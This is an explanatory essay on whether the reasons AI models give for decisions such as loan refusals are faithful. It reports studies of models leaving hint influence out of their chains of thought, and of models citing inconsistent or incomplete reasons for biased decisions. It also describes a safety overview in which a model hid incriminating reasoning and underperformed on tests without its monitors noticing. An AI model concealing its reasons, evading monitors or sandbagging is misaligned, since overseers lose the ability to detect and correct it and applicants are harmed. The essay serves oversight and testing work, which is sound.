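In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and depended more on a model's family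 and training than on its size.

Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but a word count can't establish that. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, therefore treats the presence of such words as separate from faithfulness. The measurements are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, a lender that saves only the final answer may discard the more informative text.

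An experiment on loans is closer to Ms A's case. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as job and university applications. They produced two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. They then looked for differences that changed decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

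Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when it refused the application and as acceptable when it approved it. Five of the seven models slightly favoured women without citing sex as a reason. Two favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

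The applications were synthetic, and another language model wrote the variations, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended fact. The models also date from 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to apply certain biases, some secretly and some openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret.

### Are reasoning traces still worth reading?

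A newer model's reasoning can be less revealing than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra was better able to control what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could also deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing.

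OpenAI cautions that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Because the tests concerned sabotage, they don't measure how often Astra would give a false reason for refusing a loan.

According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal computation without writing out each step. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

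There is still a good case for reading the traces. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be very informative for monitoring even if it is not a complete account of the computation. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has found that monitoring the chain of thought helps researchers reduce misbehaviour. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called the traces valuable but "fragile". A member of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help developers assess how its decisions have changed.

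A trace is most useful to a loan officer when it contains a visible mistake. If the trace for Ms A noted that the birth dates didn't match and then assumed that the default was hers anyway, the officer would know what to check. A trace with no visible mistake is much weaker evidence, because it may leave out what influenced the decision.

### Rerunning the case with one fact changed

The lender can test a stated reason without understanding the model's internal workings. It changes one fact in the saved application and runs the case again on the same version of the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on this kind of test. In its example, adding the word "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report changes the model's answer, so a faithful explanation should mention the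 secrecy.

A scorecard needs only one rerun, but a language model's answers can vary, so the lender has to run both versions many times. Suppose that a language model assessed Ms A's application and gave her short history and high utilisation as its reasons. The lender runs each version 100 times:

| Change to the application | Refusals in 100 runs | Did the model give this as a reason? | What the result suggests |
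|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – | – |
| History of four years, not 18 months | 30 | Yes | The history did affect the decision |
| Utilisation of 45%, not 85% | 88 | Yes | Utilisation had no clear effect by itself |
| A man's first name | 75 | No | The stated reasons probably left something out |

The lender can compare each difference with its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. If p₀ and p₁ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs of each version, then

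SE = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

For the history, the difference is 60 points with a standard error of about 5.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For the name, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of about 5.3, which is strong enough to investigate. However, a lender that tests twenty facts should expect about one to differ by at least two standard errors by chance. Detecting small effects takes far more runs. With refusal rates near 50%, a difference of 3.7 points equals two standard errors only after nearly 1,500 runs of each version.

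Rerunning a decision with one fact changed can show that the fact influenced the output, and can reveal that the stated reason left it out. It can't show how the model reached its answer, and it tests only the facts somebody thought to change. It can also miss a fact that mattered. If the applicant's credit history and credit utilisation were each enough for a refusal, changing only one would still produce a refusal, so the lender should also try changing both together.

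The altered application must also be realistic. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so lowering it without changing either would create an impossible application. Changing a first name may leave other clues to the applicant's sex.

A rerun also does not show that the facts are right or that the policy is justified. In the original version of Ms A's case, a rerun without the default would prove that the default caused her refusal, but not that the default belonged to another woman.

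### Do people know their own reasons?

Human explanations can be wrong in much the same way. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have had any effect.

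People can also adjust their criteria to fit the candidate they prefer, much as Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debts in two ways. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2005 that people choosing a police chief rated education more important when the male candidate had it than when the female candidate did. A loan officer could do the same with a steady job or a long credit history and still believe that she treats everyone alike.

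Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, a human decision-maker's reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person "actually reviewed". The decision record can show that an officer cited a credit report she never opened, but if she did open it, the record can't show whether it changed her mind.

A person's decision is also difficult to rerun. An officer who sees Ms A's file again with a man's name on it will probably remember it. The lender can instead give matched files to different officers, with a woman's name on half of them. Economists have used this method to study hiring. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 made-up CVs to US employers. They found that CVs with typically white names got about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. Such an experiment can find a pattern across many decisions, but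 Ms A can't learn from it whether her own officer would have approved the same application from a man.

### Should the law ask more of machines?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands for transparent AI apply a double standard. They said we accept reasons from judges and officials without asking what happened in their brains, so we shouldn't insist on a detailed account of an algorithm's internal workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard can be justified because people and algorithms make decisions differently.

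Zerilli and colleagues seem right about the explanation Ms A should get. She needs to know which facts counted against her and have a chance to correct them, whether a person or a model made the decision. A list of the model's internal calculations would not help her, just as a scan of the officer's brain would not.

It is reasonable to ask for more testing of machines than of people. A lender can rerun a model thousands of times, usually at little cost, without one run affecting the next. A hidden bias in the model can also affect every applicant. A company that can easily test whether its stated reasons are true has less excuse for not knowing.

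If only machines had to pass matched-file tests, some lenders might go back to human decisions because human biases are harder to find. Regulators could discourage this by requiring the tests wherever a large team makes similar decisions, with or without a model. A small lender with two loan officers would learn little from one because it would have too few decisions to compare.
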